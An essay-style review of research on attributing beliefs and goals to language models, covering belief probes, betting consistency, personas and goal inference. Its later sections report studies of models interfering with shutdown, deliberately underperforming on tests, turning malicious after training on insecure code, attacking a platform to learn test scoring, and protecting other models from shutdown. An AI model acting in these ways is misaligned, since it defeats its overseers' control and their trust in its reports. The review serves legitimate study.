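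Models have done worst on coherence. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) used probes to measure beliefs in pairs of statements and checked them against four inequalities that coherent beliefs must satisfy. A pair failed if it broke any one of the inequalities by more than a hundred-millionth, and no more than 0.206 percent of pairs passed in any combination of model and subject. Few people would pass such a strict test, so the result is weak evidence about whether a model's beliefs are coherent enough to be useful.

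### One number and sixteen questions

An interpretationist cares less about what a probe finds than about whether attributing a belief helps predict behavior. Smolin and Wilder tested this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) by asking whether a single number, read as a model's degree of belief, is enough to predict its answers to many different questions.

They used 500 cases in each of three domains, and each case had one unknown with a yes-or-no answer. In the medical cases, the model read a patient's profile, and the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. The Werewolf cases came from a party game in which most players try to identify the hidden werewolves. The model saw the game from one player's point of view, and the unknown was whether a particular other player was a werewolf. The social science cases described experiments, and the unknown was whether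 the average result would be higher under one condition than the other.

The model answered 16 questions about each case. Three asked how likely the unknown was, with the answer given as a number, on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or as a choice between five ranges. One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve specified when the model should act, using a probability threshold, a bet or how much worse one kind of mistake was than the other, with four versions of each.

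Suppose a model's degree of belief that a patient has kidney disease is 40 percent. If it is told to screen anyone whose probability of disease is at least 33.3 percent, it should screen this patient. If it is offered a bet that wins 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise, it should accept, because the expected gain is 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 points. If a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, the expected loss is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 from not screening and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 from screening, so the model should again screen.

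These three questions have the same switching point. A bet that wins r points or loses 1 is worth taking whenever the belief is above 1/(r + 1), and the switching point is the same when a miss is penalized r times as heavily as a false alarm. Smolin and Wilder set r at 2, 4, 9 and 19, which puts the switching point at 33.3, 20, 10 and 5 percent.

Since models answer somewhat randomly, Smolin and Wilder didn't expect them to switch exactly at the threshold. They called the hidden degree of belief z, a number between 0 and 1, and assumed that for each decision

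logit Pr(act) = a + b · logit(z)

The logit of a probability p is the logarithm of its odds, ln[p/(1 − p)]. The log odds that the model acts rise in a straight line with the log odds of its belief, with an intercept a and slope b specific to each decision. Because b must be positive, a stronger belief always makes acting more likely, and a larger b makes the change from not acting to acting more abrupt. The model is equally likely to act or not when logit(z) = −a/b. If that point is at z = 33.3 percent, then at z = 40 percent the chance of acting is about 57 percent when b is 1, 81 percent when b is 5 and over 99 percent when b is 20.

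This formula is deliberately strict because, with enough freedom in how z relates to the answers, a single number could encode any behavior. It allows only simple relationships that make sense for a belief.

Smolin and Wilder estimated a and b from some of the cases and tested them on others. For each new case, they inferred z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict all 13 decisions. They then inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers.

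### How well the number predicts

The study covered nine models: Gemma 3 in three sizes (4B, 12B and 27B), Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. Smolin and Wilder scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. For the most capable models, concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions accounted for roughly 60 to 90 percent of the variation in answers. The predictions were much weaker for the less capable models. Adding a second hidden number, or fitting a curve instead of a straight line, made almost no difference.

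A harder test was to predict answers when both the kind of question and the domain were ones the formula had never been fitted to, such as predicting a model's bets on werewolves from its decisions about whom to screen for kidney disease. This test used one formula for every framing and took the threshold from the instructions. The formula still ranked the most capable models' decisions almost perfectly, but its accuracy fell sharply for weaker models.

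Asking all 16 questions was usually unnecessary. In the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90 percent of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. It predicted less well in weaker models, which also showed framing effects. They often needed a stronger belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently. Risk aversion could explain some of this, but GPT-5.6 Terra showed little of it and mostly switched its decision close to the threshold in its instructions.

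These are good results for an interpretationist, though a very simple program could match some of them. A calculator that estimated the risk of kidney disease from age and blood pressure, then applied whatever threshold it was given, would pass the medical part perfectly but be useless at Werewolf. In Dennett's terms, the calculator is close to the original thermostat, while a model that passes in all three domains has many more connections to the world.

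The test also covers only one-shot choices about yes-or-no unknowns, and most of the questions tell the model what to aim for. Smith and colleagues describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing any two helps predict the third. Smolin and Wilder largely fixed the desires through their instructions, so they tested belief under unusually favorable conditions. Longer tasks may be harder. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models revised their beliefs roughly as probability theory requires in the early rounds of a game, but less and less well as it went on.

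### Betting against one's own forecast

Other researchers had found models acting against their stated beliefs. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral Small, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked each model for the probability of future events listed on the forecasting site Metaculus, then showed it the market's probability and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. Each model bet in line with its own forecast at most 79 percent of the time, and the GPT models often bet against their forecasts in a majority of cases.

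All the models except Gemma 2 chose the right side when the bet was on a fair coin, so they weren't simply confused by betting. Seeing the market's probability doesn't explain the results either. A forecaster who gives an event a 70 percent chance and then sees the market at 50 percent has a reason to lower the estimate toward 50, but not to bet that the event won't happen.

Pal and colleagues found milder inconsistency in other tests. They gave models trivia questions and a search tool that always returned the right answer, to use only when unsure. The models were only somewhat more likely to search when their confidence was low. When a user told them an answer was wrong, they sometimes abandoned answers they were confident in and defended ones they doubted. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models often gave useful estimates of their own uncertainty but kept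 answering even when the penalty for a wrong answer was heavy enough to make declining the better choice.

These findings seem to contradict Smolin and Wilder's, but Smolin and Wilder tested none of the models in the Pal study, and GPT-5.6 Terra is much newer than GPT-4o. The two studies also measure different things. In their main analysis, Smolin and Wilder estimate each model's switching point from its behavior. A model that accepts a 2-to-1 bet only when its belief is above 60 percent turns down many good bets, but an observer who learns its switching point can predict every choice, just as an observer can learn to predict the mistakes of Stich's boy at the lemonade stand. Pal and colleagues would count the same model as inconsistent, because they compare each bet with the one that the model's stated probability calls for.

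Pal and colleagues also concede that their methods may not measure the belief that the model acts on. The several methods they used differed in how well they matched the models' behavior. A model is well calibrated if, for example, events it gives a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. Better calibration on a task was only weakly related to acting consistently.

Models also revise their beliefs inconsistently. Bayes' theorem specifies how much a belief should change with new evidence. Suppose a patient has a 40 percent chance of kidney disease, or odds of 2 to 3. A symptom three times as common in people with the disease as in people without it triples the odds to 2 to 1, a chance of about 67 percent. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways for a model to take in evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates,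 while with others the model seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rule of thumb often did better on the task, because the probabilities used in the exact calculation were wrong.

More capable models tend to be more coherent. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* found that, among models trained only to continue text and not to act as assistants, the larger and more capable ones came closer to following the theorem. The best models still differ widely. Suppose a model gives rain a 30 percent chance, and gives a match a 50 percent chance of cancellation if it rains and 10 percent if it doesn't. It should then give cancellation a 22 percent chance overall. In *Latent Coherence* (2026), seven frontier models varied about 4.5-fold in how well they obeyed this rule. Persistent incoherence was unrelated to how long a model reasoned, and it was a sign that the model's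 answers were wrong.

### When the prompt changes the belief

Even consistent answers may last only as long as the context that produced them. Smith and colleagues told Gemini, in the standing instructions that begin a conversation, that it was Alibaba's model Qwen. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen, and usually changed its answer only when given convincing contrary evidence or a prompt close to a jailbreak. Telling Gemini to pretend to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. Smith and colleagues conclude that the original instruction changed what Gemini believed about itself.

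The MASK benchmark, which tests whether models lie, includes a scenario that casts the model as a secret service agent who knows about a breach at a secure facility and has to answer the President's questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, but wrote its reply like a scene from a novel, with descriptions of the agent's posture and voice. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it could stop role-playing, it almost always did. MASK would count its reply to the President as a lie, but Gemini may have been writing fiction.

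Shanahan's view fits the President's agent better than it fits Qwen. A model has little evidence about its own identity beyond its instructions and training, so believing the instructions isn't absurd. The harder problem is telling a changed belief from an act when both produce the same words. Human liars can often be caught doing something that doesn't fit what they said, but a chatbot's actions are mostly more words. This is also true of the "decisions" in Smolin and Wilder's study, where accepting a bet meant choosing option A. Smith and colleagues suggest studying AI agents instead, since agents can do things that contradict what they say.

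### Whose beliefs?

If the same model can believe that it is Gemini in one conversation and Qwen in another, it is unclear what holds the belief. It could be the model itself, the network with its fixed connection strengths. It could be an instance, meaning one running copy of the model together with the text it has received and produced. Or it could be a persona, a character with traits and aims that the model can enact.

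In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers favors the view that we talk to what he calls a thread, which continues through a conversation even if a different model takes over partway. He rejects the view that we talk to the model itself, partly because it behaves so differently in different conversations that no single set of beliefs fits it. He also rejects the hardware, because a conversation can move from a server in New York to one in Texas, and each server handles many conversations at once.

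Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, agree that conversations matter but would count a switch to another model as a switch to another mind. While a model processes text, it stores intermediate results and reuses them at each later word. When Claude was asked for a line to rhyme with one about grabbing a carrot, Anthropic's researchers found that it had an internal representation of "rabbit" before it wrote the first word. If another model took over after "His hunger", it would receive those two words without the plan to end on "rabbit", and might end the line with "habit".

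Smolin and Wilder measured how much the instance matters. They gave Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 30 cases from each domain and had each model reason about every case five times, without asking for a number. They then drew five independent probability estimates from each of the five texts. Shared reasoning text explained about half of the variation in stated probabilities for the same case. If the belief belonged only to the model, it shouldn't matter which text an estimate came from.

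This result also answers the doubt that a model's answers in their main study might agree only because some patients are obviously sicker than others, in which case z would describe the patient rather than the model's belief. Answers from the same reasoning text generally predicted each other better than answers from different texts about the same patient, so z also captures something about the instance. Answers from different texts still predicted each other to some extent, as expected of instances that share their training.

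Beckmann and Butlin think that personas deserve consideration too. A long conversation can gradually turn a helpful assistant into a character that claims to be conscious, which they call Aura, borrowing the name from Chalmers. They had Qwen 3 32B process such a conversation, then altered only the internal results it had stored from the assistant's earlier turns, moving them back toward the usual assistant. When asked "who are you?", the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten trials before the change and a language model in all ten afterward.

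One of Beckmann and Butlin's proposals is that a conversation that drifts from the assistant into Aura contains two minds in succession. The difficulty is that Aura would begin with access to everything the assistant had stored, rather like a person who wakes up with someone else's memories. Another proposal is that every Aura conversation with the same model belongs to a single mind. Two users could then tell Aura contradictory things about recent events, and that mind would believe both. Beckmann and Butlin don't choose between these proposals and the simpler view that each instance has one mind.

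An interpretationist can attribute some beliefs to a model, others to a particular instance of it, and others to a persona. The belief that Paris is in France helps predict almost any conversation with a model, so it can be attributed to the model. The belief that a certain player is a werewolf helps predict only an instance that has read the game, and sometimes only one that has reasoned about it in a particular way. If the persona Aura says that it is conscious, attributing that belief to the persona helps predict other conversations in which the same character appears.

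## Explaining AI agents by their goals, 2025 and 2026

Smolin and Wilder mostly told their models what goal to pursue, so only the models' beliefs had to be inferred. Someone watching an AI agent often has to infer its goal too.

### Working backward from acts

In 2009 the cognitive scientists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed that people infer goals by running rational planning in reverse. They showed volunteers animations of a figure moving around obstacles and asked which of several marked places it was heading for. A calculation based on Bayes' theorem closely matched the volunteers' answers. It uses this rule:

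P(goal | act) ∝ P(goal) × P(act | goal)

The probability of a goal given an act is proportional to how likely the goal was beforehand, times how likely the act would be for an agent with that goal.

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor with a key at the left end and a door at the right, and at first it seems equally likely to want either. Each step goes left with probability 0.88 if the agent wants the key and 0.12 if it wants the door. After one step left, the probability that it wants the key is 0.88/(0.88 + 0.12), or 88 percent. After two steps left, it is 0.88²/(0.88² + 0.12²), or about 98 percent.

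The figure of 0.88 depends on how rational we take the agent to be. A common assumption is that the probability of an action is proportional to e^(βv), where v is the action's value to the agent and β measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. This parameter turns Dennett's assumption of rationality into an adjustable number. If going left is worth 2 units more than going right, and β is 1, the agent goes left with probability 1/(1 + e^−2), or about 0.88. If β is 0, the agent moves at random, and we can't infer what it wants from its steps.

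If two goals make an act equally likely, seeing the act doesn't help us tell which goal the agent has. If a battery charger is next to the key, the agent can take any number of steps to the left without showing which of the two it is after. To find out, someone has to move the charger.

### A key, a door and 3,194 moves

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to infer the preferences of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, as it moved around a nine-by-nine text grid. The model had to fetch a key, open a locked door and reach a goal square. At each step it saw the whole grid but none of its earlier moves, reasoned in writing, then moved left, right, up or down. It made 3,194 decisions in 200 runs.

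The researchers used the exponential rule above, with β set at 1, to find the values that made the model's moves most probable. They used these values to predict its moves in situations they left out of the fitting. The predictions were right 29 percent of the time when the model had to move without reasoning, and 45 percent of the time when it reasoned first. Guessing among four moves would be right about 25 percent of the time.

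An observer who followed Dennett's recipe and simply assumed that the model wanted to reach the goal square might have predicted its moves better than one who worked out its preferences from its behavior. In an analysis of 1,276 decisions, the move that the model favored at a given point in its reasoning was among the best available 77 percent of the time. The figures suggest that Dennett's recipe would have done better, but they aren't directly comparable, because a situation can have more than one best move.

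Okcu and colleagues also measured how well the model's moves fitted its beliefs. They trained probes on its internal activity to estimate its location, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. If the probes give a 70 percent chance that the key is directly above the agent and a 30 percent chance that it is directly to the left, and reaching the key is worth 1, then going up has an expected value of 0.7 and going left 0.3. The gap between belief and action is 0.4 if the model goes left and zero if it goes up. The average gap was 0.467 before reasoning and 0.268 after.

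A small gap means that a move made sense given the decoded beliefs and inferred values, not that the move was good. The probes identified the agent's exact square 35 percent of the time before reasoning and only 13 percent after, so a clearer idea of its location doesn't explain why the gap shrank. In three cases the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway. The gap could have shrunk partly because the researchers estimated the values separately before and after reasoning, so the two measurements didn't share the same standard.

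The written reasoning strongly affected the model's choice of move. When the researchers attached reasoning from one decision to the grid from another, the model gave a 60 to 67 percent probability to the move that went with that reasoning, and only 13 to 17 percent to the move it had originally made on that grid.

These results come from one small model in one fixed maze. Larger models may be easier to predict, as they were in Smolin and Wilder's study. A maze with one obvious goal also can't show whether the method would uncover a goal nobody expected.

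### The Assistant as a character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) suggest a simpler way to predict what an AI assistant will do, by asking what sort of character it is. All three work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

Language models learn to continue text that includes stories. In one example, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. On this account, which builds on Shanahan's comparison with an actor, later training picks out and refines one character, the Assistant, so folk psychology works on the Assistant for the same reason it works on David. This would also explain how simulation could work on a machine so unlike a human brain, since the character it enacts comes largely from human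 writing.

The persona selection model can also be used to predict the effects of training. In 2025 researchers found that a model trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Marks and colleagues explain this with much the same inference as in the corridor. A malicious character is far more likely than a helpful one to put a security flaw into code when nobody asked for it, so training on such code makes the Assistant more like a malicious character. A helpful character would also write insecure code if the user asked for it, so in that case the code is not evidence of malice. When researchers added such requests to the same training examples, the misconduct no longer spread beyond the code. Marks and colleagues compare the difference to that between praising a child for bullying and praising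 a child for playing a bully in a school play.

Evidence from inside GPT-4o supports this explanation. Researchers studying the spread of misconduct in the model found an internal feature that strongly controlled it. The same feature was active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters.

Some errors don't fit any character. Models with advanced mathematical skills have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and have miscounted the r's in "strawberry". When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in its reasoning, answered that it was incorrect, then apologized and said it was correct. Marks and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the network rather than the Assistant, much as a character may say that water boils at 50°C because the author doesn't know the boiling point. This is plausible, but the same explanation could excuse almost any failed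 prediction. Predicting these errors requires knowing how the network works, which means giving up the intentional stance for the design stance.

Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much the Assistant explains. The possibilities range from a network that only simulates characters, so that all the goals belong to the characters, to one that plays the Assistant when doing so serves goals of its own. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue the user's message instead of the Assistant's reply. The user was about to flip a coin to choose between a probability puzzle, which Claude likes, and a harmful request, which it doesn't. Claude continued with the result that led to the puzzle 88 percent of the time and with the other result 1 percent of the time. Over many versions of the experiment, the network from which Anthropic had trained Claude typically gave the two results about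 equal chances. The Assistant's preferences had evidently affected what Claude wrote as the user.

Ten months later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is hard to explain with the persona selection model, which implies that training on honesty should make the Assistant more honest almost everywhere, just as training on insecure code can make it worse almost everywhere. A defender could reply that good behavior in an easy case is weak evidence of good character, because a con artist would behave well there too. But this reply explains the narrow results only after the fact, so a developer still has to test the model to find out how far a particular piece of training will spread.

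### Survival or unfinished work

In 2025 Palisade Research gave AI models a series of math problems. Partway through, it warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Some models interfered with the shutdown, most notably OpenAI's o3, which sometimes did so even when told to allow it.

Some observers inferred that the model had a drive to survive, but a model whose only goal was to finish the math would also have a reason to interfere. As with the key and the charger, more examples of the same behavior couldn't show which goal the model had.

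Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* changed the situation to separate the two motives. In its version of the original test, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately with the shutdown in only 7 percent of 1,000 runs, though the measure was strict and counted even an attempt to submit answers early as resistance. Compliance rose to 84 percent when the instructions warned Gemini that it must allow a shutdown, and to 100 percent when they made clear that this took priority over the math. It stayed at 100 percent when the researchers added that Gemini would be wiped and replaced by a newer model, which should have lowered compliance if the motive were self-preservation.

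The researchers then went back to the less explicit instructions, but asked for the shutdown after Gemini had handed in its answers. A strong drive to survive should have produced resistance here too. Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 of theirs. Google DeepMind concluded that conflicting instructions explained the resistance, though a mild preference for survival could still exist.

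Gemini's beliefs may have mattered too. In 89 percent of the runs in which it resisted despite the warning, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. If it believed this, it wasn't necessarily defying anyone.

Palisade replied that it had never claimed the models had a general drive to survive, and agreed that they interfered largely to complete their task. It disagreed about how much the new wording showed. Palisade's own attempts at clearer instructions had reduced resistance but had not eliminated it in every model. And with so many possible prompts, someone can usually find one that makes a given behavior disappear.

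A commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected that a drive to finish tasks isn't much more reassuring than a drive for self-preservation. Staying switched on helps with almost any task, so a model that cares about finishing its work has a reason to resist shutdown wherever its instructions don't rule this out. But unlike a model that wants to preserve itself, a model that resists only to finish its work should accept shutdown once the work is done, as all three models did.

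In 2026, Gerson and Aditya, who worked in the AI safety training program MATS, got a similar result with models that seemed to fail a test on purpose. They gave DeepSeek R1 an arithmetic test and a document stating that any model scoring above 50 percent would lose some of its abilities instead of being deployed. R1 could score nearly 100 percent, but it scored 50 percent or less in about 60 percent of runs. Although this looked like self-protection, the prompt also included a sentence saying that the testers wanted to see whether R1 could be deployed, and R1 often took this as a request to score low. When Gerson and Aditya removed that sentence and made the consequences look less like instructions, low scores fell to between 4 and 7 percent of runs. Similar changes reduced o3's rate from 32 percent to zero, although the evidence about o3's motive is weaker because its full reasoning isn't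 available.

Sometimes an agent acts from several motives. In a companion study, Aditya and Gerson asked the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors. The company's files showed that its main client was using its product to spy on an ethnic minority in Myanmar. Kimi added a warning to the email 65 percent of the time. When the researchers removed the ethically troubling material, the rate fell to 35 percent, and it approached zero only when they also removed several other possible reasons for a warning. Kimi added a warning 88 percent of the time when writing to the company's board, but only 29 percent when writing to a reporter and 11 percent when writing to landlords. The recipient's financial stake probably mattered too, since a purely ethical motive wouldn't explain these differences.

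Kimi's own explanations were a poor guide to its motives. Removing the ethical material had the largest effect, but Kimi cited many reasons at once, and ethics wasn't the one it cited most. Aditya and Gerson consider changing the prompt or setting by far the best way to test a suspected motive, but it is hard to know exactly what each change altered. For instance, switching the country from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference until they had removed several of the other reasons.

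After OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how a test scored them, not to steal its answers.

In all these cases, investigators relied on the models' written reasoning to suggest possible motives. That may become harder because, according to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

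### The chimpanzee comparison

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on whether AI systems secretly pursue their own goals with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory. In one case, the psychologist Herbert Terrace taught signs to a chimpanzee named Nim, then found from videotapes that Nim was often copying signs his teachers had just made. Summerfield and colleagues urge AI researchers not to repeat these mistakes.

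The shutdown dispute supports their warning. A transcript of a model interfering with its own shutdown is a striking anecdote, but either motive could explain it. The most informative runs were those in which the model had finished its work and let the shutdown happen.

Lujain Ibrahim and Myra Cheng argue that human-centered assumptions can also hide what is distinctive about language models. For example, language models have miscounted the r's in "strawberry." A model usually receives text in chunks of several letters, so it doesn't receive the word letter by letter. Someone who attributes the mistake to carelessness will expect the model to do better if it tries harder, and may never look at how it receives text.

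Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, accept that we can describe AI systems as if they had goals, but treat whether they really have intentions as a separate question. They compare the impression of a mind behind fluent text to seeing faces in clouds, and warn that more consistent conversation might only strengthen the illusion. This is a good reason to distrust impressions, but a description that correctly predicts what a model will do in a new situation has been tested, unlike the impression of a face in a cloud.

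*Would this change your answer?* (2026) turns this test into a procedure. Its system, CHIVE, looks for unexpected responses in real conversations, proposes an explanation for each, and tests the explanation by editing the prompt. An explanation is good if it helps predict how the model will respond to related prompts, whether or not it describes what happens inside the network. By this standard, "it wanted to finish the math" is a good explanation of Gemini's behavior and "it wanted to survive" is a poor one, because only the first correctly implies that Gemini would accept a shutdown after finishing the math.

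Other explanations are not yet well supported. In a University of California study reported by Fortune (2026), models acted to keep other models from being shut down. The researchers suggested that the models might be imitating human loyalty, might dislike harming other agents in general, or might feel "something resembling AI solidarity". A general dislike of causing harm should lead a model to protect a person as readily as another model, while solidarity among AIs should lead it to favor the other model. To tell these motives apart, an experiment would have to give models the chance to protect people as well as other models.
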